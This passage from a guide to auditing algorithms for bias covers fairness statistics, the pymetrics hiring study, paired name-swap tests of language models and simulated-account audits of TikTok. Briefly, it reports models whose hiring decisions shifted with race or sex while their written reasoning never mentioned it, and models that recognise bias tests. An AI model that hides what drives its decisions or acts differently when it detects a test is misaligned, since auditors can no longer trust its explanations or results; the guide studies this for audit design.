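| Fraudulent claimants flagged | 150 | 75 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 80 | 90 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 25% |
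| Share of group flagged | 23% | 16.5% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 35% | 55% |

An honest person is equally likely to be flagged in either group. But the system flags more of group A, and more than half of its flags in group B are wrong. No amount of tuning will make all of these figures equal, because a formula ties them together. If b is the base rate (the share of the group that is really fraudulent) and w is the share of flags that are wrong, then:

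false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × w/(1 − w) × (1 − false negative rate)

When base rates differ between two groups, but the same share of flags is correct in each and the false negative rates are equal, the false positive rates must differ, unless the system never flags an honest person or never catches a fraudulent one. If the agency wanted the same share of flags to be correct in both groups while still catching 75 percent of the fraud, it could wrongly flag only 40 of the 900 honest people in group B, or 4.4 percent, compared with 10 percent in group A. If it instead flagged 23 percent of each group, it would wrongly flag at least 130 honest people in group B, or 14 percent.

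The auditor has to decide which figure matters most. An honest claimant has most reason to care about the false positive rate, while an investigator deciding how far to trust a flag needs to know what share of flags are wrong. Hiring audits mostly rely on selection rates, because nobody finds out how rejected applicants would have done in the job. This selective labels problem also makes false negative rates and base rates unreliable when an agency investigates only the claims it flags.

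### Sample size and results that are not significant

An audit with too few people will miss even large disparities. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two selection rates, the auditor needs about this many people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₁ − s₂)²

The figure 1.96 is the cut-off for significance, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80 percent chance. For selection rates of 50 and 40 percent, n is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 per group. The rule of thumb given earlier for collecting test cases is a rounded version of this formula.

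With 30 people per group, the chance of detecting the same difference is about 12 percent. If 15 of 30 White applicants pass, the result is statistically significant only if seven or fewer of the 30 Black applicants pass, which is less than half the White rate. Adding people to the larger group barely helps, as the chance is still below 20 percent with 1,000 White applicants and 30 Black ones.

A result that is not significant is therefore weak evidence of fairness. Suppose an audit finds that 15 of 30 White applicants and 12 of 30 Black applicants passed, a difference of 10 percentage points. The value of z is 0.8, and a vendor might report that the audit found no significant disparity. But the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 15 points in favour of Black applicants to 35 points in favour of White applicants, so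 the audit has ruled out very little. A company could also make a non-significant result more likely by testing fewer people.

It is better to set the largest tolerable difference in advance and then check whether the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the system is fair, and it takes a lot of data. With a limit of 5 percentage points and selection rates around 50 percent, an audit would need about 770 people per group even if the two observed rates were equal.

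### Testing many jobs and many subgroups

Large audits can flag differences that arose by chance. If an auditor tests 100 jobs at the usual 5 percent significance level and the tool is perfectly fair in all of them, about five will still show a significant difference. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is above 99 percent.

One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. With 100 jobs, a result would count only if chance would produce it less than 0.05 percent of the time, which requires a z-score of about 3.5 or more. This nearly always prevents false alarms, but it also misses many real disparities.

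The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict. It allows some false alarms but limits their average share of flagged results, usually to 5 percent. The auditor first calculates a p-value for each test, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups had equal chances. The auditor then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit of 0.05 × its rank / the number of tests. The auditor finds the last p-value that is no higher than its limit, and flags that test and all those before it.

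Suppose five jobs have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.6. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the auditor flags three jobs. The auditor would flag four without correction and only one with the Bonferroni correction.

Another problem with impact ratios is that they compare every group with the one that had the highest selection rate. If an audit covers many small groups, one of them will probably have an unusually high rate by luck, which lowers every other group's ratio.

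Single-trait results would have understated the problem in *Gender Shades*, and they can also hide a problem completely. A hypothetical tool might select every Black man and every White woman, and nobody else. If the four combinations are equally common, it selects half of Black people, half of White people, half of men and half of women. All the single-trait ratios are 1.0, although the tool rejects every Black woman and every White man.

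Ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 full combinations, or 59,048 groups if a group may also be defined by only some of the traits, such as "women over 40". A computer can check all of these, although most will contain too few people to judge. With many more traits, or with groups defined by complicated rules, listing every group becomes impossible. A reliable shortcut is unlikely to exist, because Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) proved in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* that checking rich families of subgroups for unfairness is equivalent to a learning problem that computer scientists believe no algorithm can always solve in a reasonable time.

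That result concerns the worst case, and Kearns and colleagues also searched real datasets with ordinary learning algorithms. An auditor can similarly train a model to predict from people's traits whom the system treats badly, then test the groups it identifies on fresh data. A disparity that also appears in the fresh data is good evidence of a real difference, but finding none is much weaker evidence that no disparity exists, because the algorithm may have missed the affected group.

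Their measure also multiplies each subgroup's disparity by its share of the population, so a gap of 30 percentage points that affects 1 percent of people counts as only 0.3 points. This keeps tiny groups from dominating the search, but an auditor worried about a particular small group should test it separately.

### What happens when jobs are pooled

When there are too few applicants per job, auditors may be tempted to pool applicants across jobs. Suppose the vendor of the earlier tool, which passed 50 percent of White applicants and 30 percent of Black applicants, also uses it for a second job.

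| | White applicants passing | Black applicants passing | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 200 of 400 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.6 |
| Job 2 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 220 of 400 (55%) | 1.0 |
| Both jobs | 250 of 500 (50%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 1.0 |

The pooled data show no disparity because most Black applicants applied for job 2, where they did slightly better than White applicants, and this cancels out the large gap in job 1. The 100 Black people who applied for job 1 were still at a disadvantage.

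Pooling can also create a disparity that exists in none of the jobs. Suppose an employer accepts 60 percent of applicants for one job and 20 percent for another, regardless of race. If 400 of 500 White applicants choose the first job and 400 of 500 Black applicants choose the second, the pooled selection rates are 52 percent for White applicants and 28 percent for Black applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.54.

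An auditor can combine jobs without this second error by calculating the shortfall within each job and adding the results. In job 1 of the table, 46 percent of all applicants passed. At that rate, about 46 Black applicants would have passed instead of 30. In job 2, the expected number was 216, and 220 passed. The net shortfall across both jobs is 12 people. The Mantel-Haenszel test, which is based on this method, gives a z of about 1.9 here, just below the cut-off. The test is useful when many small jobs show differences in the same direction. It can miss a serious problem in one job if differences in other jobs offset it, so it does not replace the separate results.

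### The pymetrics study

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) showed how much this matters in practice. The study analysed 4,197,168 applications that the vendor pymetrics had screened. They came from 3,372,132 people and were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants to these positions play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. An applicant who scores above 0.5 is "recommended". The models did not recommend 41.8 percent of applications, and since a position attracted 2,404 applications on average, an employer was unlikely to look again at the ones that were not recommended.

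The company supplied the data voluntarily under a written agreement. It could not veto the findings, but it had 30 days before publication to remove confidential information and could ask for up to 30 more to file patent applications. If the findings were negative, it could start fixing the problems and have its efforts described in the publication. Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice, so the company could have ended the work early. The researchers could not share the data and had access only until the end of 2025, so anyone wanting to check the analysis would need a new agreement.

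Researchers at pymetrics had previously found no differences large enough to prompt scrutiny, with an average impact ratio of 0.93 for Black compared with White candidates across 60 jobs. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues report in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* that the company said it tested its models against the four-fifths rule before releasing them and retrained those that failed. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that the training did include this constraint.

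When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the applications, they also found no ratio below the threshold. The selection rate was 58.3 percent for White applicants and 52.5 percent for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. They then tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Ratio below 0.8 and significant | Still significant after correction | Share of the group's applications going to those positions |
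|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 | 82 | 25.87% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 | 47 | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 | 6 | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 | 4 | 0.82% |

Of the 1,746 positions, 772 could be tested for Black applicants, and the 82 positions are 10.62 percent of those. The last column counts applications, but Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the research team, gives the 26 percent as a share of Black applicants. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one affected position was higher, at 30.70 percent. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the affected positions at the same rate as the most selected group, they would have advanced another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people.

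The Benjamini-Hochberg correction removes 40 of the 46 positions flagged for Hispanic applicants but only 54 of the 136 flagged for Black applicants. If it works as intended, only about four of the remaining 82 positions for Black applicants are false alarms, so chance is a poor explanation for them. Bommasani and colleagues add that the uncorrected figures may be just as relevant to enforcement, since a regulator can choose to investigate a single employer.

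The study doesn't establish why the models failed in use after pymetrics had checked them. The people in the company's test data may have differed from those who later applied. A model can treat two groups alike in one set of people and not in another, especially when the sets have as little in common as applicants to a bank and applicants to a warehouse.

About 60 percent of applicants had no race recorded. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask, and some applicants presumably declined to answer. The data contained no names from which to estimate race, so the researchers relied entirely on what applicants reported. They expect their totals to be too low because they could not count affected applicants whose race was unknown, and could not test positions where too few applicants reported their race. That seems right, but the percentages could be too high or too low if the applicants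 and employers with race data differ from those without it.

Small samples probably also hid some disparities. As the researchers describe it, the minimum of 30 counts all applicants who stated their race, so a position could qualify with only a few Black applicants. Many of the 690 positions without a confirmed disparity may have had too little data to detect one.

Adverse impact by sex alone was rare, appearing against women in 17 positions and against men in one. When groups were defined by both race and sex, a larger share of applications went to positions with adverse impact against the applicant's group than when they were defined by race alone. The share was 43.84 percent for Black women and 35.43 percent for Black men. Part of this increase may be an artefact, because each combined group's selection rate was compared with the highest rate among a larger number of groups. Despite their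 higher percentage, Black women had a slightly higher pooled selection rate than Black men.

The study does not show that any employer broke the law. The researchers had no data on how well applicants would have done the jobs, and could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have worked equally well. The results also cover only one vendor's games up to 2022, and a tool that reads résumés may behave differently. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

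Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure adverse impact for each position, including under New York City's law requiring employers to publish impact ratios. The Office of Legal Counsel, which criticizes the Uniform Guidelines, also has reason to agree, because it insists that plaintiffs trace a disparity to a particular employment practice. Plaintiffs cannot do that with an average over 156 employers.

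### Applicants rejected everywhere

Impact ratios compare groups, but the pymetrics data can also be used to follow individuals across employers. Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10 percent for all four. Among the 522 people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected about 21, or 4 percent, for all ten.

Some people will be rejected everywhere by bad luck. If decisions were independent, the probability of being rejected for all of k positions would be:

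(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

where s₁ to sₖ are the positions' selection rates. At the average rejection rate of 41.8 percent, this comes to about 3 percent for four positions. The researchers did the calculation properly, with the actual selection rates of the positions each person applied to, and found more people rejected everywhere than independence would predict, whatever the number of applications.

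The system's design explains some of this. pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for any application within the next 330 days, so one set of poor results can count against someone at several companies. Employers also shared 42 of the models, although few applicants were scored by the same model twice.

It is harder to say how much of the excess comes from relying on one vendor. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with data from *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), for which Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies. Rejections in that data matched the independence formula closely. But the fictitious résumés were designed to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants vary in ability, so even employers using different methods would tend to reject the same weak candidates. Bommasani and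 colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality, so they could not separate this effect from that of a shared vendor. A better comparison would follow the same real people through several vendors' systems.

The researchers also asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, and obtained results for 939 people. Each person was recommended by at least 52 models. Because no one would apply for 495 jobs, the team repeated the exercise with random selections from the models each person might plausibly have encountered, based on where people with overlapping applications had applied. An applicant would need to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of rejection by every model below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. In the real data, 84 percent of people had applied to only one position.

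## Paired tests of language models

A recruiter can give a language model a job advertisement and a résumé and ask whether to interview the applicant. An auditor can ask the same question thousands of times, changing only the applicant's name. This repeats Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with a model in place of the employers. Such tests cost very little. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) paid $14.68 for about 37,000 answers from commercial services.

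Researchers have run many such tests, with mixed results. Some models favour White applicants, some favour Black applicants, and many show no measurable difference. Much of the variation seems to come from how the researchers built their tests.

### The procedure

1. Choose a neutral case, such as a résumé or a patient description that gives no hint of the person's group. The case must leave the model something to decide. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included each patient's own pain rating, and two of their four models copied that number every time. No disparity could have appeared, so they removed the rating.
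2. Add a cue. The auditor makes one version of the case for each group, usually by inserting a name.
3. Write the prompt, meaning the instructions that surround the case, and keep it the same for every version.
4. Fix the answer format. The model might answer yes or no, give a score, estimate a salary or rank several candidates.
5. Repeat the test with many cases, several names per group and several runs of each prompt. Models choose their words partly at random. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero reduces the variation but doesn't always remove it.
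6. Subtract one result from the other within each pair, and test whether the average difference could be due to chance.

Auditors often do the last step with a regression:

result = baseline + disparity × group + case effect + name effect + chance

"Group" is 1 for one group's version and 0 for the other's. The case effect accounts for differences in résumé strength, and the name effect reduces the risk of mistaking the effect of one unusual name for a group difference. If every case appears equally often under every name, the estimated disparity is the average paired difference. The regression is still useful for calculating the margin of error, and it can adjust for other factors, such as a candidate's position in a list.

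Running a model more times does not make up for testing too few cases. Young and Matthews wrote six cases and compared seven groups of patients with White men. If a cue has no effect, the chance that all six cases differ in the same direction is 2/64, or 3.1 percent. A strict correction for seven comparisons requires a p-value below 0.7 percent, so at least nine cases are needed for a significant result, however many times the model answers each one. The researchers therefore relied mainly on 50 other cases, which a clinician had written for an earlier project.

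Auditors also need to know how often a model changes its answer to an identical prompt, because this variation can otherwise look like serious bias. Google's Gemma 3 changed its decision about strong opioids in 17.9 percent of comparisons between two runs of the same prompt, and in 19.3 percent when the patient's stated race or sex also differed.

### Tests of hiring decisions

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models on 6,006 real US job postings. They made four pairs of applicants for each posting, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

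GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 94 percent of pairs. In 953 pairs it accepted only the White applicant, and in 443 only the Black applicant. The gap is therefore (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. The usual test for paired yes-or-no answers, McNemar's test, ignores the pairs that agree. Leaving out a small correction, it is:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

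Here b is the number of pairs in which only the applicant from the first group was successful, and c is the number in which only the applicant from the second group was. For GPT-3.5-turbo, z is above 13, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Four pairs from the same posting are not fully independent, but the gap remained clear when Gao and colleagues treated each posting as a single unit.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 points and 3.01 points (Llama-3.1-8B), although two of these gaps are not significant after correcting for testing 14 models. The other four, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no significant racial gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender gaps favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

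Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that developers' efforts to align newer models caused it. That is plausible, but the test included only one model from the older generation and did not cover how any model was trained.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two sexes and six ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent. Differences by race were less consistent. With the ordinary recruiter prompt, 19 of 30 racial comparisons were significant for GPT-3.5 and none were for Llama.

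These versions differed in more than their names. In one example, Mrs. Emily Walker is an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", while Mr. Ryan Allen is "technical" and a "technical lead". Keita and colleagues used 300 of the résumés to separate the effect of the name, title and pronouns from that of the description. With the descriptions held constant, a male name, title and pronouns raised the ordinary recruiter's estimate by 1.2 to 1.5 percent in three of four models, and had no significant effect in GPT-4o-mini. For the senior expert, the effect was significant only in Llama. Masculine descriptions raised the estimate by 1.0 to 2.9 percent in all eight combinations of model and evaluator. Part of the original gap may have little to do with sex, because a technical lead and a people manager do different work, although men and women may well describe themselves differently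 on real résumés.

The two studies conflict most clearly over DeepSeek. DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women by 2.12 points when Gao and colleagues asked it whom to interview. In the other study, a DeepSeek model acting as an ordinary recruiter estimated higher pay for men even when the descriptions were the same. The studies may have used different versions, but a model could also prefer to interview women and suggest paying them less. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Nghiem and colleagues in which the same two models did both.

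### Tests of pain treatment

In the United States, patients from racial and ethnic minorities receive less treatment for pain than White patients. Young and Matthews tested whether 17 language models reproduce this pattern, using 24 configurations that differed in settings such as whether the model reasoned before answering. The prompts either stated the patient's race and sex or gave only a name, and the models rated the pain and decided whether to offer opioids.

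None of the 1,386 comparisons with White men remained statistically significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. When the correction was applied to each configuration separately, six remained significant, all showing a higher pain rating or more opioids for Black patients. The largest of these differences in pain ratings was 0.17 points on a scale of 0 to 10. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with reasoning on, offered opioids to Black patients about 10 percentage points more often than to White men.

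Differences between models were much larger than any racial disparity found here, so a hospital's choice of model could affect treatment far more. On the clinician's cases, the share of answers recommending the high opioid dose for a White man ranged from 6 to 93 percent across models.

The study is better evidence about pain ratings than about opioid decisions. On the clinician's cases, it rules out rating differences of more than about a quarter of a point but leaves open differences of up to 16 percentage points in some opioid decisions. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on those cases also offered White men an opioid at least 95 percent of the time, so they could not have offered one to any other group much more often.

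### Models that cannot judge the candidates

A tool that gives everyone the same score will pass any paired test. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, checked for this problem in 13 versions of eight chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Each chatbot scored three résumés from 1 to 100 under 18 names. The disparities had no consistent direction across chatbots and jobs. The fast version of Grok looked the fairest, because its average score was the same for every group in two of the three jobs.

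Webster then submitted the résumés for the wrong jobs. For a human resources manager post, Grok gave the human resources résumé 92, a bank call centre team manager's 92, and a finance manager's 89. The fast version of ChatGPT gave them 83, 61 and 24. Because Grok barely distinguished between these résumés, its even scores for different names are poor evidence of fairness.

Some of Webster's other results are harder to interpret because the baseline was a résumé marked "Name Redacted". The fast version of Gemini scored the weakest résumé lower with any name than with none, which might be an effect of the redaction itself. Comparing the named groups with one another avoids this problem. The résumé scored 8 points below the baseline with white women's names and 17 to 24 points below it with every other group's, although each group had only three names.

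*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) used 210 résumés for 14 jobs and varied the applicants' qualifications as well as their names. The four models tested generally favored better-qualified applicants, more clearly when they gave scores than when they only passed or failed a candidate. They showed little or no bias for names associated with race or with Indian castes. This finding is more convincing than Grok's result because the models distinguished stronger candidates from weaker ones.

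### Names, dialect and other cues

Most of these tests use names, but a model can also infer someone's race or sex from other cues. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four cues using 14.8 million prompts. Users asked for advice about their health, salary or legal rights, and the correct answer never depended on race or sex. The cue was a first name, an explicit label such as "Black male", an earlier conversation with a real person from the group, or, for race only, African American English.

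The three models and three kinds of advice made nine combinations. In eight of the nine, at least two cues gave clearly opposite racial disparities, and the same was true for sex. The researchers also counted how often a single cue disagreed with the direction that most cues gave in the same combination. It did so in 32.4 percent of comparisons for race and 22.6 percent for sex. They conclude that an audit with one cue would get the direction wrong about that often. This slightly overstates the result, because the majority is not always right, and a cue with almost no effect can fall on either side of zero by chance. The clear reversals are better evidence that the choice of cue matters.

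One reason for the disagreement is that models often miss a cue. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race, it identified Black users 99 percent of the time from an explicit label, 9 to 36 percent from a first name, depending on the list of names, and less than 2 percent from an earlier conversation. A test that uses only names may therefore find no disparity because the model did not infer race from them. This need not apply to every test, since the chatbots in Webster's study all classified the names correctly when asked directly.

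Cues also change the prompt in other ways. Rewriting a question in African American English changes its grammar and vocabulary, and adding an earlier conversation introduces new topics and makes the prompt longer. OLMo 2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than those of the other two models. It may have reacted only to the wording. The disparity still matters, because someone who writes in that dialect would get different advice even if the model never inferred their race.

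A résumé can reveal a candidate's ethnicity and sex even without a name. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés written for Singapore. The languages a candidate spoke helped the models infer ethnicity, and hobbies helped them infer sex. Résumés with details associated with Chinese or White men did better than those with details associated with Malay or Indian women.

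### Ratings, rankings and list position

Lukk tested whether the answer format could explain the conflicting results. Fourteen models judged 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. The models favoured people from ethnic minorities when rating requests one at a time, but ranked some minority groups slightly lower when comparing several requests side by side. In a third format, the models divided $10,000 among the requests. When the requests differed only in the names, the models mostly split the money equally and the racial gap was $36. The gap was $121 when the requests also described different situations.

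Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked whether the reversal between rating and ranking also occurs in hiring, lending and emergency medicine. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each field had 12 base cases, which appeared under 40 names. The models rated cases from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked four cases at a time.

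The models always declared a tie when ranking applications that were identical or differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so these rankings were uninformative. The researchers therefore mixed stronger and weaker applications in the main ranking test, and rotated the names so that each racial group appeared equally often at every quality level and in every position in the list.

The 36 planned comparisons were between Black, Hispanic and Asian people and White people, and between women and men, in three fields and three formats. None was significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. There were still hints of a small advantage for Black names in the ratings, of 0.047 points in hiring and 0.045 in lending. The lending result has a z of about 3, which would easily be significant in a study with a single comparison.

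Being listed first improved an application's rank by 0.11 places. This was at least as large as any measured effect of race or sex on the rankings, although the data can't show which effect is really larger. Roy and colleagues also found that the order of two résumés affected which one a model chose. An auditor who always listed the White applicant first would measure this effect of order as racial bias.

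Vohra and Ravikiran made a similar mistake in a side experiment on prompt wording. With one new wording, Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower than White ones. But the schedule had paired the Black names with weaker applications, and the gap almost disappeared when the researchers compared the same applications.

### Planted disparities and detection limits

A test may find no disparity because it isn't sensitive enough. To check for this, Vohra and Ravikiran added disparities of known size to the rankings from emergency medicine and reran their analysis. One unit in the sizes below is roughly one place in the ranking.

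| Planted disparity | Disparity the analysis found | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably detected disparities of 0.25 and above but could not distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. The largest racial disparity in Lukk's rankings was only 0.067 places.

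The sample-size formula above also gives a detection limit, the smallest disparity a test is likely to find. It is about 2.8 times the standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance. The first hiring rankings had a standard error of 0.090 places, so the limit was 0.25 places. Vohra and Ravikiran then collected 3,000 more rankings, which reduced the limit to 0.074. The confidence interval was then narrow enough to rule out a hiring penalty for Black names as large as Lukk's.

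The tests could not rule out the reversal in the other two fields, where the limits for rankings were 0.13 places in lending and 0.23 in emergency medicine. The models were also allowed to declare ties, so the reversal might still appear when a model has to rank every candidate without ties. Disparities could also appear in real use because the tests used names as the only cue, kept prompts short, and turned reasoning off wherever the provider allowed it.

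Adding an artificial disparity to the results tests the statistical analysis, but it can't show whether the models detected the names. An average gap near zero can also hide differences in how a model treats particular qualifications. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) reports that a model gave sex and ethnicity very little weight overall, yet its scoring still varied between groups.

### More realistic prompts

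Tests with short prompts can also miss disparities that appear in a more realistic setting. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no disparity when they used simple hiring prompts that included an instruction not to discriminate. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all recommended interviews for Black applicants 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for White applicants.

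Small changes to the prompt had large effects. The gap disappeared when the models explained their reasoning before answering, and returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Across the study, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black or female applicants. Removing the mentions of diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed. The model's reasoning never mentioned race or sex, so reading its explanations would not have revealed their influence.

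Later studies support parts of this result. Gao and colleagues gave the models real company names and job titles, and most of the newer models favoured Black and female applicants, though usually by much less than 12 points. Vohra and Ravikiran tested another kind of realism by asking for answers in the format that automated software uses, and found no effect. They did not add company descriptions, so their result may not hold for an employer that does.

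Models also often recognise such tests. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) found that prompts resembling a bias test change the measured bias, so a test whose purpose is obvious may not show how a model behaves in ordinary use.

### Designing a sound test

An auditor should start with the prompt and answer format that the organisation actually uses, then try at least one other format. If the model compares candidates, the auditor must rotate their order. The auditor must also test several cues that real applicants or patients would reveal and report each result separately, because a disparity from names and an opposite one from dialect could cancel out if averaged.

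When a paired test finds no disparity, two controls help to show whether that result is informative. Auditors can add an artificial disparity to the results to see whether the analysis detects it, and they can include cases with real differences in qualifications to see whether the model can judge them. Running some prompts twice without changes gives a baseline for random variation.

The auditor should also decide in advance how small a disparity the test has to detect. For yes-or-no answers, the number of pairs needed is about:

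n = 7.84 × share of pairs with different answers / (smallest gap worth detecting)²

The factor 7.84 is 2.8 squared, and a short trial run can estimate the share of pairs in which a model gives different answers. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers in 5.8 percent of pairs, so detecting a gap of 2 percentage points would take about 1,140 pairs, each from a different job posting. For Llama-3.1-8B, which gave different answers in 15 percent of pairs, it would take about 3,000. Detecting the same gap without pairing would take about 9,800 applicants in each group if half of all applicants were accepted.

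## Testing online platforms from the outside

In a paired test of a language model, the auditor controls everything the model receives. Nobody outside TikTok has that control over a TikTok feed, which depends on who is watching and what they watched before. Every like or skip also changes what comes next, so an auditor can't draw up a fixed list of test cases. In *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis*, Bodo, Helberger and colleagues (2017) point out that anyone could once find out what newspapers and television had shown their audiences, but only the recipient can see a personalised feed.

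### Five methods

In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy (2021) reviewed 62 audits of public-facing systems and classified the audits by method, using definitions based on Sandvig and colleagues' proposal.

- In a code audit, researchers obtain the program's code and read it.
- In a direct scrape, they query the platform systematically, often through an API (an interface that a platform provides for other people's software).
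- In a sock puppet audit, they run simulated accounts that pose as users.
- In a carrier puppet audit, they also pose as users, but their actions reach real people. An auditor might buy two job advertisements to see whether the platform shows one of them mainly to men. Real job seekers then see the advertisements.
- In a crowdsourced audit, real users test the system for the researchers. Bodo and colleagues built a browser plug-in for a similar purpose, to monitor the personalised content that consenting users received on an approved list of websites.

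Audits of personalisation mostly rely on simulated accounts or volunteers, because scraping can reveal what a platform contains but not who sees it.

### How a simulated-account audit works

1. Define the profiles. The auditor chooses a trait to test and decides how the platform will learn of it, for example from a date of birth, a display name or the location of the internet connection.
2. Create matched accounts that differ only in that trait. They need the same kind of device and should register at about the same time, because the platform may react to either.
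3. Script the behaviour. The script determines what each account searches for, watches, likes and skips. New accounts have no history, so the auditor usually spends the first day or so giving them interests.
4. Add control accounts, which have the same profile and the same script as each other.
5. Run all the accounts at the same time and record everything the platform shows them, including items they skip.
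6. Compare the difference between profiles with the difference between identical accounts.

Identical accounts can get different results by chance, so the controls give a baseline for that variation. Repeating an identical prompt does the same in a test of a language model.

The earlier rule of thumb for sample size also applies here, but the auditor counts accounts instead of videos, just as a language model test needs more cases rather than more runs. Each profile needs about 16s²/d² accounts, where s is the standard deviation of the result among identical accounts and d is the smallest gap worth detecting. If s and d are both 5 percentage points, each profile needs about 16 accounts.

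### Advertising shown to minors on TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act bans platforms from showing users they know are under 18 advertisements based on profiling. The Act counts something as an advertisement only if someone pays the platform to promote it, so the ban does not apply when a make-up brand pays an influencer to praise its products. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) tested whether TikTok tailors either kind of advertising to minors.

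In December 2025 the team ran four pairs of accounts, each with one user aged 16 or 17 and one aged 20 or 21. The team indicated the users' ages to TikTok only through their dates of birth. The two accounts in a pair had the same sex, the same interest (beauty, fitness, gaming or politics) and a German internet connection. After a day of searching for its topic, each account browsed for an hour a day for ten days. A language model classified each video by whether it matched the account's interest. The account played matching videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them, and skipped all others immediately.

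A second model examined three frames of every video and sorted the advertisements into three types: formal ones that TikTok was paid to show, ones that the creator had labelled, and unlabelled ones. Two researchers checked 113 videos by hand and agreed with the model on about nine in ten. The model performed poorly on the politics accounts, whose feeds had filled with AI-generated satire and Pakistani politics, so the team dropped those two accounts. TikTok showed the other six accounts 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 contained advertising.

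The under-18 accounts saw 28 formal advertisements, 14 labelled creator advertisements and 223 unlabelled ones. To measure tailoring, the team took the share of an account's advertisements that matched its interest and subtracted the share on that topic among same-age accounts with other interests. The table combines labelled and unlabelled creator advertising.

| Interest | Matching ads, under-18 account | Ads on that topic, other under-18 accounts | Gap, under-18 account | Gap, adult account |
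|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 136 of 148 | 5 of 89 | 86 points | 60 points |
| Fitness | 40 of 45 | 10 of 192 | 84 points | 67 points |
| Gaming | 41 of 44 | 0 of 193 | 93 points | 87 points |

For formal advertisements shown to adults, which TikTok may lawfully tailor, the gap was only 10 to 16 points.

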